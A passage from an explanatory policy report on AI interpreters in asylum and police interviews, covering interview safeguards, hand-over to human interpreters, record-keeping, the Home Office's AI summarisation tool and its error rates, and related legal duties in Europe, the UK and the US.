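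An asylum interview has equally high stakes but is seldom as urgent, and the authority knows the applicant's language in advance. Saving money or shortening a queue is therefore a poor reason to use an AI interpreter. The strongest reason is that no interpreter is available for the applicant's language, even remotely or by relay, and the applicant would otherwise wait indefinitely. But nobody is likely to have tested the system well in that language. An authority that goes ahead should have a bilingual person check the recording before it refuses the claim. If it cannot find one, it should not rely on any disputed wording.

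### Before the first question

No trial has tested a complete procedure for interviews with an AI interpreter. Experiments support back-translating the officer's questions, and research on memory supports asking open questions. The other steps here come from professional guidance or from reasoning about known errors.

The interviewee first needs to know that software will translate the conversation and that it can be wrong. Spulak recommends a professionally translated explanation, which should also cover how the court will use and store what people say. The authority should not use the AI interpreter to translate this notice. It can record the notice in each language and play it aloud, so that it reaches people who cannot read.

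People can only really refuse an AI interpreter if they have an alternative. The task force's guidance, as Spulak summarises it, says that people should be able to decline AI and be confident that a human interpreter will come in a timely manner. For some languages, nobody can promise that. The officer should then state the actual wait, because a person may accept an hour's delay but not another four months in a hostel. Agreeing to AI only to avoid a long wait does not show confidence in the software, so the authority should record what options the person had. Whether such consent has legal force is a separate question. The interviewee can answer by pointing to one of two printed cards, so that the AI plays no part in this decision. A refusal should never count against them.

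The officer next checks the language and dialect. "Do you understand the interpreter?" is a poor test, for the reasons given earlier. To judge how well a person speaks English, the North Carolina Office of Language Access Services (2025) suggests open questions, including a request to describe things in the courtroom. An officer can test an AI interpreter by making the same request of an interviewee, because she can see the room too. If he says that there is a broken clock above the door and the screen shows "a clock above the door", she can spot the missing word. She can also ask him to name something on the table that is not his and to say what day it was yesterday, which tests how the system handles a negation and a date.

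This check can expose a bad match between speaker and system, but passing it is weak evidence of a good match, because someone may describe a chair in standard vocabulary and a beating in dialect. The officer should therefore also ask where the interviewee grew up and what they call their language, and compare the answers with the language varieties the authority has tested. The supplier's list of languages is not enough for this, because it can leave out many varieties. Spulak notes that in May 2025, Microsoft's help page for one speech recognition service listed only two of the 23 national forms of Spanish, those of Spain and Mexico.

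If the check fails, continuing in whatever English the interviewee has is risky. The North Carolina office warns that anxiety makes people worse at understanding and speaking a second language, so someone who chatted easily in the corridor may not cope with an interview in English.

### Asking and confirming

The officer should ask one short question at a time, in complete sentences, and repeat a name where "he" could mean two people. The officer should also avoid idioms and negative questions. In some languages, "yes" in reply to "Did you not report it?" means "I did not report it", so "Did you report it?" is safer. CEPEJ recommends short, segmented questions and one speaker at a time when a court has to use an unqualified interpreter, and the same precautions make sense for an AI interpreter.

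Short turns are harder to ask of the interviewee. They help the software, but an interpreter told Good that they can make people lose track of what they were saying. For asylum hearings with human interpreters, CEPEJ suggests simultaneous interpreting through headsets, which lets the applicant give a full account without stopping. An AI interpreter would probably handle a long, spontaneous account badly. One compromise is to let the interviewee speak freely first, with a button to mark when they have finished, and use the English translation only to learn which topics came up. The officer then goes back over the important parts in short turns and bases the written account on those. This makes people tell parts of their story twice, which is another reason to use a human interpreter for accounts of torture or rape.

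The interviewee can give some information without the AI interpreter. They can write names in their own script and point to dates on a calendar that shows both the Afghan and the Western months. They can also write numbers as digits, though the officer will need a chart to read Dari digits. Metro South Health in Queensland prints a blank weekly calendar and a clock face without hands on a card for patients, and an interview room could use a similar card. If the interviewee points at their own body or a photograph, the officer should say what she sees, such as "You are pointing to your left knee", and let the interviewee correct her. CEPEJ gives similar advice for gestures in court, so that the record contains more than the word "there".

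Read-back means repeating an account or a detail to the person who gave it so that they can confirm or correct it. It is most useful for names, dates, numbers and negations, but careless wording can make it worthless. Suppose a man says that he could not go to the police, and the AI translates this as "I did not go to the police". If the officer reads back "You did not go to the police", he will agree, because that is also true. The officer needs to offer both meanings: "Did you decide not to go to the police, or was it impossible for you to go?" She should not just repeat the English sentence on the screen, because the AI may translate it back into his original words, and the mistake would stay hidden.

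An open question can also check the interpretation, but less obviously. In the earlier example, the AI interpreter wrongly placed an Afghan woman's uncle at home when armed men arrived. The officer could ask, "Who was in the house when the men came?" If the woman lists only her mother and two sisters, the officer can spot the error. Asking "So your uncle was at home?" might reveal it too, but only if the woman hears the question correctly and feels able to contradict an official. Open questions can also check whether someone has understood an explanation. After telling someone that they may take a break, the officer can ask what they will do if they get tired. She will learn more from the answer than from asking "Do you understand?"

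Open questions should come before read-back. Milne and May, who study investigative interviewing, explain that people reconstruct memories rather than replay them, and that wrong information after an event can change what a witness recalls. A mistranslated read-back could have this effect, which is another reason to read back only the few facts likely to decide the case. Milne and May also report that witnesses recalled events less accurately after talking to chatbots that validated and elaborated their accounts. That research concerns chatbots rather than interpreters, but it is one more reason to prevent an AI interpreter from adding its own encouragement.

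The interviewee should be able to see the source text, meaning the software's transcript of their words in their own language. This is the only display on which the Afghan woman could have noticed that "was not at home" had become "was at home". It requires a system that produces a transcript, such as a chained one, an interviewee who can read, and a pause long enough to read it. Even then people overlook mistakes, as Harrington's transcript-checking experiment showed, so an interviewee's silence does not confirm the text. The officer should also be able to see and check the transcript of her own words. She can use automatic warnings too, with the limits already described.

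The officer and the interviewee each need a way to stop the conversation without relying on the AI interpreter. A red card for each of them would do, or a button that freezes the screen. The officer should demonstrate it and have the interviewee try it once, since someone afraid of officials may not use it unprompted. Neither should have to give a reason for stopping. Whoever stopped the conversation can then point to the doubtful sentence, or ask for a repeat or a human interpreter.

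### Handing over to a human interpreter

The task force's guidance calls for a way to switch from AI to a human interpreter at any time. This means arranging before the interview for an interpreter to be on call. If switching would postpone the interview for weeks, the officer will be inclined to excuse one more confused answer. Fixed triggers for switching take some of that pressure off her.

| Trigger | What the officer does | What to ask again |
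|---|---|---|
| The system does not support the dialect, or the interviewee cannot follow it | Stops at once | Everything, starting with the notice and any rights |
| Two attempts to repair the same point fail | Stops questions on that subject and calls the interpreter | The point, and every answer that depends on it |
| An answer contradicts an earlier one or a document | Does not challenge the interviewee through the AI | Both answers, with separate open questions |
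| The interviewee becomes distressed | Offers a break, then asks how they want to continue | Only what the decision requires |
| A simple conversation turns to rights, consent or an allegation | Stops before the next question | The explanation, and any answer already given on the subject |
| Either side asks for a person | Hands over without asking why | Whatever seemed wrong, and the decisive facts |

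Nobody has tested these thresholds. A limit of two failed repairs may be too high for a date of birth and too low for the spelling of a village. Some contradictions will be real, and the officer still has to ask about them, but through a human interpreter who can say whether the two answers used the same word.

If an interviewee becomes distressed, the officer should let them choose whether to switch to a human interpreter, rather than switching automatically. One person may be crying because the machine keeps mishearing them, while another may find it easier to speak without another stranger listening. If the interviewee wants to continue with the AI interpreter, the officer can move to an easier subject and leave the painful one for a human interpreter.

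After a human interpreter takes over, the officer needs to ask the decisive questions again, in open form and without first reading out the AI version. The interpreter should not continue from the last English sentence on the screen. An interviewee who hears "You said your uncle was at home" may go along with it, or may look evasive when they deny it. The old wording could also influence the interpreter. Once the new answer is complete, the officer can ask about any difference from the earlier translation.

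She should not treat that difference as a change in the interviewee's story until someone has compared both versions with the original speech, which is possible only if the authority kept a recording. Asking again also burdens the interviewee, who has already answered once. For a long or painful passage, a bilingual reviewer may be able to correct the AI rendition from the recording, so that the officer needs to ask about only a few gaps. If the AI interpreter used the wrong dialect from the start, the authority should discard its version and begin again.

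### Two ways to combine AI and human interpreters

A person and a machine can also share the work, and the two main hybrids divide it in opposite ways. The SAFE AI Task Force (2025) has released part of a toolkit to help organisations decide when to use AI, when to combine it with human interpreters and when to use only human interpreters.

A human can interpret while reading a live transcript of the speech. *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting* tested this with four trainee interpreters and scripted medical consultations. Overall interpreting quality was higher with software support, and the improvement was statistically significant when the trainees saw a full transcript or a ChatGPT summary of it. Displaying only numbers and terms made no significant difference, although interpreters often miss these details.

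These results are encouraging but come from a very small pilot that measured one direction of interpreting. The trainees also worked without notes, so part of the benefit may have come from having any written support. The study cites earlier work in which captions also helped professionals, but in simultaneous interpreting. The main danger is that interpreters copy the software's mistakes, as happened when a transcript omitted "oedema". Interpreters should therefore be free to switch the transcript off, and should rely on what the speaker said when the transcript differs. UK asylum interpreters cannot currently use this aid because the Home Office code forbids them to use AI during an assignment.

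In the other hybrid, the AI interprets and a bilingual person monitors it. ATA considers live correction of AI output unworkable because the monitor would have to listen, compare and edit while the conversation continued, and system delays or breakdowns would add to the workload. This objection is strongest for simultaneous interpreting. In an interview with short turns, the monitor could interrupt only when something important was wrong. The system could also hold each rendition until the monitor released it, though this would slow the interview.

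Having a person monitor an AI interpreter seems to offer an authority little in most cases. The monitor has to understand both languages, follow every turn and stay alert through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. A qualified interpreter who can do that could interpret the interview directly. Milne and May point out that even experts tend to defer to confident, well-presented AI output, so a monitor may also accept a fluent error they would not have made themselves. The arrangement makes more sense when the available person understands both languages well but cannot interpret under pressure. No trial appears to have measured how many critical errors such a monitor would catch.

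A cheaper variation brings in a qualified interpreter only near the end, to go through the decisive facts with the interviewee. This might take twenty minutes of a three-hour interview, so a scarce interpreter could serve several applicants in a day. The check would catch a wrong date or a lost negation among the facts the officer had already identified, but it would be much less likely to recover something the AI interpreter had left out. The human interpreter should therefore begin with an open question about what happened before turning to the officer's list.

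## The interview record and later review

An error that nobody catches during an interview goes into the written record, and everyone who later works on the case relies on that record. In the first example, a man threatened by a militia said "I could not go to the police", and the interpreter rendered this as "I did not go to the police". Suppose the interpreter was an AI system and neither the man nor the officer noticed the error.

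### One answer from the interview to the appeal

The officer types the English sentence into the transcript. A summary might turn it into "He did not seek help from the authorities", which is broader than the transcript and even further from what he said. The caseworker deciding the claim may never have met him. She doubts that a man in fear of his life would not even try the police, and refuses the claim. According to Good, most refusal letters say the applicant's story lacks credibility because of alleged inconsistencies or conflicts with information about the country.

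The man's solicitor then takes a witness statement through a human interpreter, who correctly translates his words as "I could not go to the police". The file now contains two versions, and the second looks like an excuse he thought of after reading the refusal letter. At the appeal hearing, his barrister starts by asking him to confirm that both the interview record and the statement are true. If he says yes, he has confirmed a sentence he never said. The Home Office's representative then cross-examines him, largely to find inconsistencies.

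An appellant whom the judge disbelieves can appeal further only on points of law. Appellants rarely attend those later hearings, which usually have no interpreter. Good observes that ambiguities from the earlier interpreting can go unnoticed there, because lawyers and judges are by then arguing over a shortened written version of what people said.

The officer or caseworker could have stopped this early by asking the man why he had not gone to the police. *Asylum Interviews in the UK* (2026), an audit by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, suggests that officials often leave such doubts unexplored. The auditors observed interviews, read case files and talked to Home Office staff in late 2024 and early 2025. EIN, an immigration law information service, reproduces the main findings in *UNHCR publishes audit of Home Office asylum interviews, calls for improvements*. Of 60 interviews, 27 ended with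 credibility issues unresolved, and in 17 of those cases officials decided the claim without interviewing the applicant again. The auditors also found refusals based on doubts that nobody had put to the applicant.

Observers identified interpreting problems in half of the interviews they watched. Some interpreters summarised answers instead of translating them in full, or talked with applicants without being asked to. An observer who does not know the applicant's language can notice both problems, because a long answer gets a short translation or the officer waits while the interpreter and applicant talk. That observer would not notice "could not" being translated as "did not", so the proportion of interviews with some interpreting error may well be higher than half.

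UNHCR recommended training for officers on working with interpreters and refresher training for interpreters on their code of conduct. The Home Office accepted seven of the ten recommendations in full, but accepted the one on interpreter training only in part.

### Why an English transcript cannot reveal the error

The transcript contains the officer's questions as she asked them and the man's answers as the interpreter rendered them, but not the interpreted questions he heard or the answers he gave in his own language. "I did not go to the police" would appear whether he had said "did not" or "could not", and even a careful reader could not tell which.

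Mohammad Shehadeh makes a similar point in a 2026 article for the Refugee Law Initiative, a research centre at the University of London. He writes that the official record shows what the interpreter produced, but the system treats it as a verbatim account of what the applicant said. A practitioner told him that one person gave the same account at two hearings and seemed coherent at one and inconsistent at the other, although the only difference was the interpreter. In another case, a lawyer found that the Arabic word *bab* had been translated as "gate" when it meant "door", which prolonged the proceedings. Shehadeh is a school student who spoke to two practitioners, one interpreter and one professional standards body, so his article illustrates the problem but cannot show how common it is.

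Applicants may correct the interview record, but the man could not find the mistake unless someone translated the record for him. According to Good, interpreters at Home Office interviews no longer have to read the transcript back routinely at the end. Tribunal rules in force since November 2024 are stricter for witness statements. If a statement is in English and the witness does not understand English, the witness and the interpreter must both sign to confirm that the interpreter has read it back and that it is accurate. The Home Office can therefore challenge the man's statement, which has been checked this way, with an interview record that may not have been read back to him.

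### When applicants blame the interpreting

Applicants who tell a tribunal that the interpreting was faulty get mixed results. Durdiyeva (2026), in *Cultural, linguistic and procedural barriers to access to justice*, describes a man who said he had been shot in the shoulder. His doctor's notes mentioned only a "traumatic injury", and the first judge disbelieved him and rejected his explanation that language barriers had made the notes inaccurate. The Upper Tribunal found that the judge had wrongly assessed his credibility and the expert evidence, and it kept none of the findings. In another case, the first judge held an applicant's statement that a young woman's mother had "beaten" her against him. The Upper Tribunal judge said that the word need not mean a serious assault and that nuance lost in interpreting should not damage the applicant's credibility.

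A Sudanese applicant whose age was in dispute did less well. He said the interpreter at his age assessment had not understood his dialect of Arabic and wrongly told the assessors that his whole family lived in one tent. But he had signed a form confirming that he understood the interpreter. He said he had not known he could complain, but the judge dismissed his criticisms as lacking substance. A recording could have shown what he said about the tent.

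An applicant who persuades a judge that something went wrong may still gain nothing. In one case, an Upper Tribunal judge held that interpreting errors alone would not make a strong case for sending the appeal back. In another, the applicant's lawyer had not asked him at the hearing about an inconsistency he might have blamed on the interpreter, and the judge found no unfairness.

Durdiyeva drew her sample at random from 4,080 Upper Tribunal decisions. Most asylum cases never reach that tribunal, so these examples show how judges reason about interpreting errors but not how often such errors change a result. She recommends that decision-makers treat minor inconsistencies cautiously when an interpreter was involved. This is sensible, but a judge who has only the English record cannot tell a mistranslation from a changed story, so a cautious judge will sometimes excuse an applicant who did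 change his story.

### What the authority should keep

To find out what went wrong in an interview with an AI interpreter, a reviewer needs more than the English transcript.

| What to keep | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Original audio of both speakers | What each person said, including hesitations |
| Source-language transcript | Whether the speech recogniser got the words right |
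| Rendition, including any synthetic speech | What the listener read or heard |
| Time stamps | Which words each rendition covers, and whether the system cut anyone off |
| System version and settings, including the selected language | Which other interviews may contain the same fault |
| Warnings shown | What the officer had reason to doubt |
| Corrections | Who changed what, when, and what the text was before |

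In the militia case, the audio would show that the man said "could not". If the source-language transcript also has "could not", the recogniser worked correctly and the translation program made the mistake. The authority can then use the system version to identify other interviews to check. With only the audio and the English, a reviewer could correct this man's record but would find it much harder to identify the cause or anyone else it had affected.

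Reviewers need the audio as well as the source-language transcript. In the earlier Dari example, the recogniser lost the syllable that made "was at home" negative, so the transcript would match the wrong translation. A direct model produces no transcript, so the authority would need someone who knows the language to work from the recording.

Corrections should appear beside the original text and not replace it. If the officer asked three questions because of a wrong rendition and the system later overwrote it, her questions would make no sense to a reviewer, and the man's puzzled answers might look evasive. Shehadeh wants the record to state who interpreted and with what qualifications, so that a reader can take this into account. For an AI interpreter, the version and settings serve the same purpose.

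### Weighing the record against privacy

An asylum recording may contain an account of rape or torture, and the names of relatives still living under the government the applicant fled. A leak could endanger both the applicant and these relatives. Deleting the names would not make the recording anonymous, because people could still recognise the applicant's voice, and it would remove some of the words AI interpreters most often get wrong. Some applicants may say less if they know a machine is storing everything.

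These are good reasons to restrict access to recordings, but not to delete them early. The applicant often needs the recording most, since without it a complaint about interpreting is the applicant's word against an official document. Durdiyeva gives the average wait in the UK's immigration and asylum tribunals as 63 weeks, so an authority that deleted recordings after a year would lose many of them before the appeal was heard.

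A reasonable rule would be to keep the recording until the claim and any appeals are over, and for a fixed period afterwards in case someone discovers a fault in the system. The authority should encrypt it, log everyone who opens it and give the applicant or their lawyer a copy. The supplier should not keep the speech or train on it. Version numbers and settings contain no testimony, so the authority can keep them for much longer.

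Privacy also limits how people can check a record. A solicitor who cannot afford a second interpreter may paste the transcript into a public chatbot. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability*, a commentary on a 2026 Upper Tribunal decision, warns lawyers that uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege. Anyone who needs to check a translation should have access to a secure tool or, better, a bilingual person.

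### The Home Office's summarisation tool

Since 27 April 2026, UK caseworkers have been able to read an AI summary of an asylum interview as well as the transcript. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) produces the summary using a large language model. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

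When an applicant has spoken through an interpreter, ACS works from the interpreter's English and does no translation itself. It would repeat that the man did not go to the police, because nothing in its input could correct the error. It could also omit a detail that might have exposed it. For example, if the man said later in the interview that militiamen were standing outside the police station, a caseworker reading the whole transcript might wonder whether he had been able to go in.

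The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots of the tool in 2024. Caseworkers who had summaries took on average 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group. Assessors found similar quality in a sample of decisions from both groups. But specialists had checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete, so the finding about quality applies only to summaries that had passed this check.

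Pilot users also had reservations. In a survey with 26 responses, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. To keep the pilot technically simple, the designers did not have the summaries show where in the transcript each statement came from, so a caseworker who doubted a statement might have to search 50 pages for its source.

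Results after the rollout look worse. Of the 203 summaries that Home Office specialists had checked since then, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The published counts do not account for the other 19. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) traces these results to the Home Office's answers to freedom of information requests. Open Rights Group assembled most of what the public knows about the tool from such answers and from questions that two MPs put to ministers.

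The 22% is not directly comparable with the pilot's 9%, because the newer test is stricter about usefulness and more lenient about omissions. In live use, a summary fails if the specialist judges it unhelpful for getting to know the case or gives it 2 or less for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary.

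Some of the first judgements may also have been too harsh. Summaries that fail or raise a concern go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 summaries reviewed a second time failed again. If all 56 came from the original 203, about 15% failed twice, which is still more than in the pilot. If specialists chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate is roughly 16% to 28%, allowing only for sampling error.

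Open Rights Group says that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Illingworth says the Home Office has not disclosed how many it generated, but he gets about the same percentage by assuming one summary for each of the 17,515 cases that the department handles in an average month, or about 70,000 in four months. If his estimate is right and the sample was representative, about 15,500 summaries would have failed, and specialists would have checked almost none of them. Many would probably not have affected the decision, but the Home Office cannot know which ones did without checking them.

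The department relies on caseworkers to catch these errors. Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nobody requires them to check the summary against the transcript. Illingworth adds that the 23 minutes saved came from time spent reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. But someone who already knows the outline of a case can read faster without skipping anything. The figures imply that review time fell from about 72 minutes to 49, but the evaluation does not show whether caseworkers read less of the transcript.

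The applicant could spot a missing or distorted fact more easily than anyone else. But the Home Office does not tell applicants about the tool, and Alsherif and Deen report that applicants cannot see or correct the summaries. Showing applicants the summary in their own language would let them object to errors. Linking each sentence of the summary to the matching transcript lines and audio would also help.

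In October 2026, Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relayed a report that the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration was considering an investigation. The inspector would not confirm this. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions, that nobody can use the tools in isolation, and that it will publish updated evaluations.

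### A scheme for reviewing AI-interpreted interviews

The Home Office already samples its asylum decisions, and the results are poor. AIDA's *Regular procedure*, part of a database on European asylum systems, reports that only 52% of decisions met the department's own standards in 2024. It also cites the National Audit Office, which noted that 42% of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025 had "significant or fail errors". But even a perfect score would not show that the interpreting was sound, because a reviewer who reads only the English file could approve a well-reasoned decision based on a mistranslated answer.

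Complaints are a poor substitute for sampling. Illingworth found that the inbox where caseworkers can report bad ACS summaries received seven reports in four months. An inbox for interpreting errors would probably receive even fewer, because caseworkers can compare a summary with the transcript, but only those who know the language can compare an English answer with the original speech.

An authority that uses AI interpreters should therefore draw two samples of its own. A random sample, in which every interview has a known chance of selection, gives an estimate of how often errors occur. A risk-based sample covers interviews where errors are likely or would do most harm, such as those in a newly added dialect, those with many warnings or repeated questions, and those followed by a refusal that relies on an inconsistency. The authority should report the two separately, since combining them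 would overstate the system's error rate.

The random sample needs a minimum number of interviews in each language. Suppose an authority holds 10,000 interviews a year and reviews 1% of them. If 2% of interviewees speak a particular language, only about two of the 100 reviewed interviews will be in that language. If a fault affects one in ten interviews in that language, the chance of it appearing in the sample is 19% with two interviews and 96% with 30. If the authority holds fewer than 30 interviews a year in a language, it should review them all. It should publish the results for each language separately.

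Bilingual reviewers compare the audio with the renditions, using the error categories from pre-purchase testing. They should not know whether the authority granted or refused the claim, because a reviewer who knows of a refusal may search harder for errors or hesitate to undermine a colleague. The risk-based sample should therefore include some grants, or the reviewers could guess the outcome from the selection. A caseworker who has not seen the decision can then judge which errors matter to a claim of that kind. No one should compare the errors with the reasons for the decision until the caseworker has finished.

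When reviewers find a serious error, the authority should correct that case at once, then find out whether the error was isolated or systematic. If the translation program caused the fault, the authority can search the stored source-language transcripts of every interview that used the same version for the expression it mistranslated. If the recogniser caused the fault, those transcripts will also be wrong, so the authority will have to run a corrected system on the old audio to list likely cases. A bilingual person should check each one, because the corrected system may make new mistakes.

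People facing removal should come first. The authority should suspend their removal, tell them about the fault in a language they understand, and inform their lawyers. It should also withdraw any summary based on the faulty transcript. A caseworker who has not read the earlier refusal should take over the case, because the refusal may influence the new decision even though the record of the answer it relied on has changed.

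Someone needs the authority to order all this. ICIBI's *An inspection of the Home Office's use of language services* (2020) found that the UK's borders and immigration system had no recognised "owner" for language services with the resources and power to fix problems. An owner would be even more necessary with an AI interpreter, because the staff who buy the software, conduct the interviews and defend the appeals may each know only part of what went wrong.

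Bilingual reviewers are scarce, and for some languages the only qualified people may be the interpreters the AI system was meant to replace. A full review of a three-hour interview takes at least three hours of listening. Reviewers can save time by checking the decisive answers and a random selection of other turns. If an authority cannot find a reviewer for a language, it cannot know whether the system works in that language, which is a strong reason not to use it there.

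### Machine-translated words in court

In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a state trooper in Kansas who did not speak Spanish used Google Translate to ask a driver he had stopped for permission to search the car. The search turned up cocaine and methamphetamine. The app had translated "Can I search the car?" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which means "Can I look for the car?" The federal district court excluded the drugs from evidence because the government had not shown that the driver understood the request and freely agreed to it. It also rejected the argument that the trooper had relied on the app in good faith, since he could have obtained a more reliable translation.

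The court reached this conclusion by considering the Spanish that the driver received. An English-only record would have shown a clear request and apparent agreement. The burden of proof also helped the driver, because the government had to prove that he consented, and doubt about the translation counted against it. An asylum applicant has to establish his own claim, so doubt about a translation is more likely to count against him.

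Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes how a British judge came across machine translation by accident. On 5 October 2026, the First-tier Tribunal decided the appeal of a man who said he belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood in Egypt. A witness, YR, had supplied a letter confirming the man's membership. The letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format" or "more neutral wording", which the judge recognised as the kind of text a chatbot adds for its user.

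YR had first told the judge that he wrote the letter with someone's help and that his daughter translated it. When the judge asked about AI, he said that he had written it himself in Arabic and translated it with ChatGPT, and that his daughter had then compared the two versions. The judge called it unfortunate that the tribunal, rather than the solicitors who filed the letter, had to notice this.

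The tribunal did not decide whether a ChatGPT translation deserves less weight than a human one. The advocate opposing the appeal did not argue that it does, because a person had helped check this one. He argued that YR's evidence went further than the appellant's own. YR was at least there to answer questions, and he had written an Arabic original that could be compared with the English. The check he described was weaker than it sounds, because his daughter was not an independent reviewer and had missed, or left in, a sentence he never wrote. Without that sentence, the tribunal might never have learned that ChatGPT had translated the letter.

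## Legal duties and responsibility for errors

Judges usually learn of a mistranslation long after it happened, as they did with the Kansas trooper's phone app, but the state's legal duty to interpret properly arises earlier. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules before AI interpreters were a practical option. They generally assumed that an interpreter would be a person, but few of the rules explicitly require one.

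### Criminal cases in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone charged with a crime to a free interpreter if they cannot understand or speak the language used in court. In *Kamasinski v. Austria* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities who appoint an interpreter may also have to check whether the interpreting is adequate if they learn of a problem. The Italian authorities failed to do this for Amanda Knox.

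The European Union's *Directive 2010/64/EU* (2010) requires states to provide interpretation without delay to suspects who do not speak the language of the proceedings, including during police questioning. The interpretation must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair, and suspects must be able to complain if it is not. States must take "concrete measures" to ensure this quality and must try to set up registers of independent, qualified interpreters.

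In case C-564/19, decided in November 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what those measures must achieve. Hungarian police had questioned a Swedish man about suspected firearms offences through a Swedish interpreter, and he was later tried in his absence. The judge had no information on how the police had chosen the interpreter, whether anyone had checked the interpreter's ability, or whether the interpreter and the suspect had understood each other. The Court held that interpreting must be good enough for suspects to understand the accusation, and that national courts must be able to review its quality. A court may not convict someone in their absence if poor interpreting left them uninformed of the accusation, or if nobody can establish how good the interpreting was.

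That last condition would be hard to meet with an AI interpreter if the police kept only a transcript in their own language. The judge would know which product was used but not whether the suspect had understood it. If the police had kept the audio and had test results for the suspect's language, they might be able to prove more about the quality of the interpreting than the Hungarian police could with a human interpreter.

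The directive does not expressly forbid AI interpreters. It lets interpreters work by video, telephone or internet unless fairness requires them to be in the room, but that rule concerns human interpreters working remotely and is hard to read as permission to replace them. A state that tried an AI interpreter would have to justify it by the quality of the interpreting, and the published evidence on official interviews is not yet sufficient to do so.

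### Asylum interviews

The Convention's right to a fair trial does not cover asylum decisions. In the EU, applicants rely instead on the Asylum Procedures Regulation (Regulation 2024/1348), which has applied since 12 June 2026. It entitles them to an interpreter when they need one to communicate properly in the interview. The authority must make an audio recording of the interview and, before it decides the claim, let the applicant comment on mistranslations in the written record.

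This standard concerns whether two people can communicate, and an AI interpreter could in principle meet it. The recording would help show whether it had. The right to comment is less useful to an applicant who cannot read the record.

In the UK, paragraph 339ND of the Immigration Rules requires the Home Office to provide an interpreter at public expense wherever necessary, and to select one "who can ensure appropriate communication". The word "who" suggests a human interpreter, although a court might give it little weight. The rule sets no qualification or accuracy standard. When members of the House of Lords proposed standards in 2025, the Home Office minister Katz (2025) replied in a letter, *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill*, that the current provision was sufficient and balanced need against value for money. The letter also confirms that the department issues its asylum forms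 and refusal letters only in English.

The common law adds some protection. In *Dirshe* (2005), the Court of Appeal held that an applicant who had no lawyer or interpreter of their own at the interview was entitled to have it tape-recorded. Without a recording, the applicant could not adequately challenge the official interpreter's work. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to an AI interpreter, which cannot give evidence about what it heard.

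### Police interviews in England and Wales

Code C, issued under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE), is harder to reconcile with AI. It makes chief officers responsible for arranging appropriately qualified, independent people to interpret. Except in urgent cases, police may not interview a suspect who needs an interpreter without a person capable of interpreting. When officers keep a written record, the interpreter must make a note of the interview in the suspect's language and certify its accuracy. The note is for use if the interpreter has to give evidence in court.

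Software can produce a transcript in the suspect's language, but it cannot certify one or answer a barrister's questions about it. A police force that relied on an AI interpreter alone would therefore breach Code C as it stands. The interview would not automatically be excluded from evidence, because the judge has to decide whether admitting it would make the trial unfair. Code C covers suspects, so police have more freedom to use AI in interviews with witnesses. Victims are separately entitled to an interpreter under the Victims' Code.

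### The United States

Constitutional due process requires competent interpreting in American deportation hearings. In *Perez-Lastor v. INS* (2000), a case brought by a Guatemalan man who spoke Quiché, a Mayan language, a federal appeals court looked for words that the interpreter had demonstrably got wrong, answers that did not fit the questions, and signs that the witness could not follow. The man also had to show that better interpreting would probably have changed the result.

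Those tests suit an interpreter who is visibly struggling. They would seldom catch a fluent error such as "did not" for "could not" unless someone had kept the original audio.

US federal policy on language access has weakened since 2025. On 1 March that year, President Trump made English the official language and revoked an order from 2000 that had told agencies to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services. In July, the Justice Department withdrew its earlier guidance and encouraged agencies to consider the responsible use of AI and machine translation as a cost-effective way to communicate, but it set no accuracy standard for these tools. The Constitution and the 1964 civil rights law against national-origin discrimination by bodies that receive federal money still apply, but officials have less guidance on how to comply.

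The agency that runs the immigration courts had already withdrawn its own guidance, on 6 February 2025. According to the law firm Miller Mayer, the guidance set out how judges should give everyone a full and fair opportunity to present their case, including through interpreting into their preferred language. The agency's acting director, Sirce Owen, said it was still committed to professional interpreting "in all appropriate cases". The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *An Overview of Trump 2.0 Policies* (2026) still listed the withdrawal at the end of August 2026. It also listed new pressure on judges to work faster, including hearings for 100 or more people at a time. An AI interpreter, which needs no booking, could look very attractive under those conditions.

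Kocher's *AI Comes to Immigration Court* describes the same agency's policy on generative AI, which neither bans such tools nor requires people to disclose that they used them. Lawyers who file false citations or evidence produced by AI risk professional discipline. The agency tells judges to watch for errors in their own decisions, but Kocher worries that they may escape consequences for careless use while lawyers do not. A duty to disclose would be particularly useful for translations, since a fluent English document doesn't show how it was translated.

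### Proposals for courts

Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 292, introduced in May 2025, would let courts use AI "in lieu of or in addition to an interpreter" in civil and criminal cases. Slator's *Proposed Wisconsin Bill Could See Courts Introduce AI Interpreting and Translation* reports that 20 other representatives supported it. A co-sponsor called it a first step in a pilot programme, but the bill contains no guidelines for one. It lets each court decide whether to use AI and does not limit that use to minor matters.

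The bill responds to a real shortage of interpreters. Judges have delayed hearings because no interpreter was available, and counties pay most of the cost. The bill would also allow interpreters to work by telephone or video in criminal trials, which is a less risky remedy than AI. Of Wisconsin's 71 certified Spanish interpreters, 31 live in other states. Remote work would make them easier to use, and the legislature could permit it without permitting AI. The bill was before the Assembly's Judiciary Committee when Slator reported on it, and it is unclear whether it went any further.

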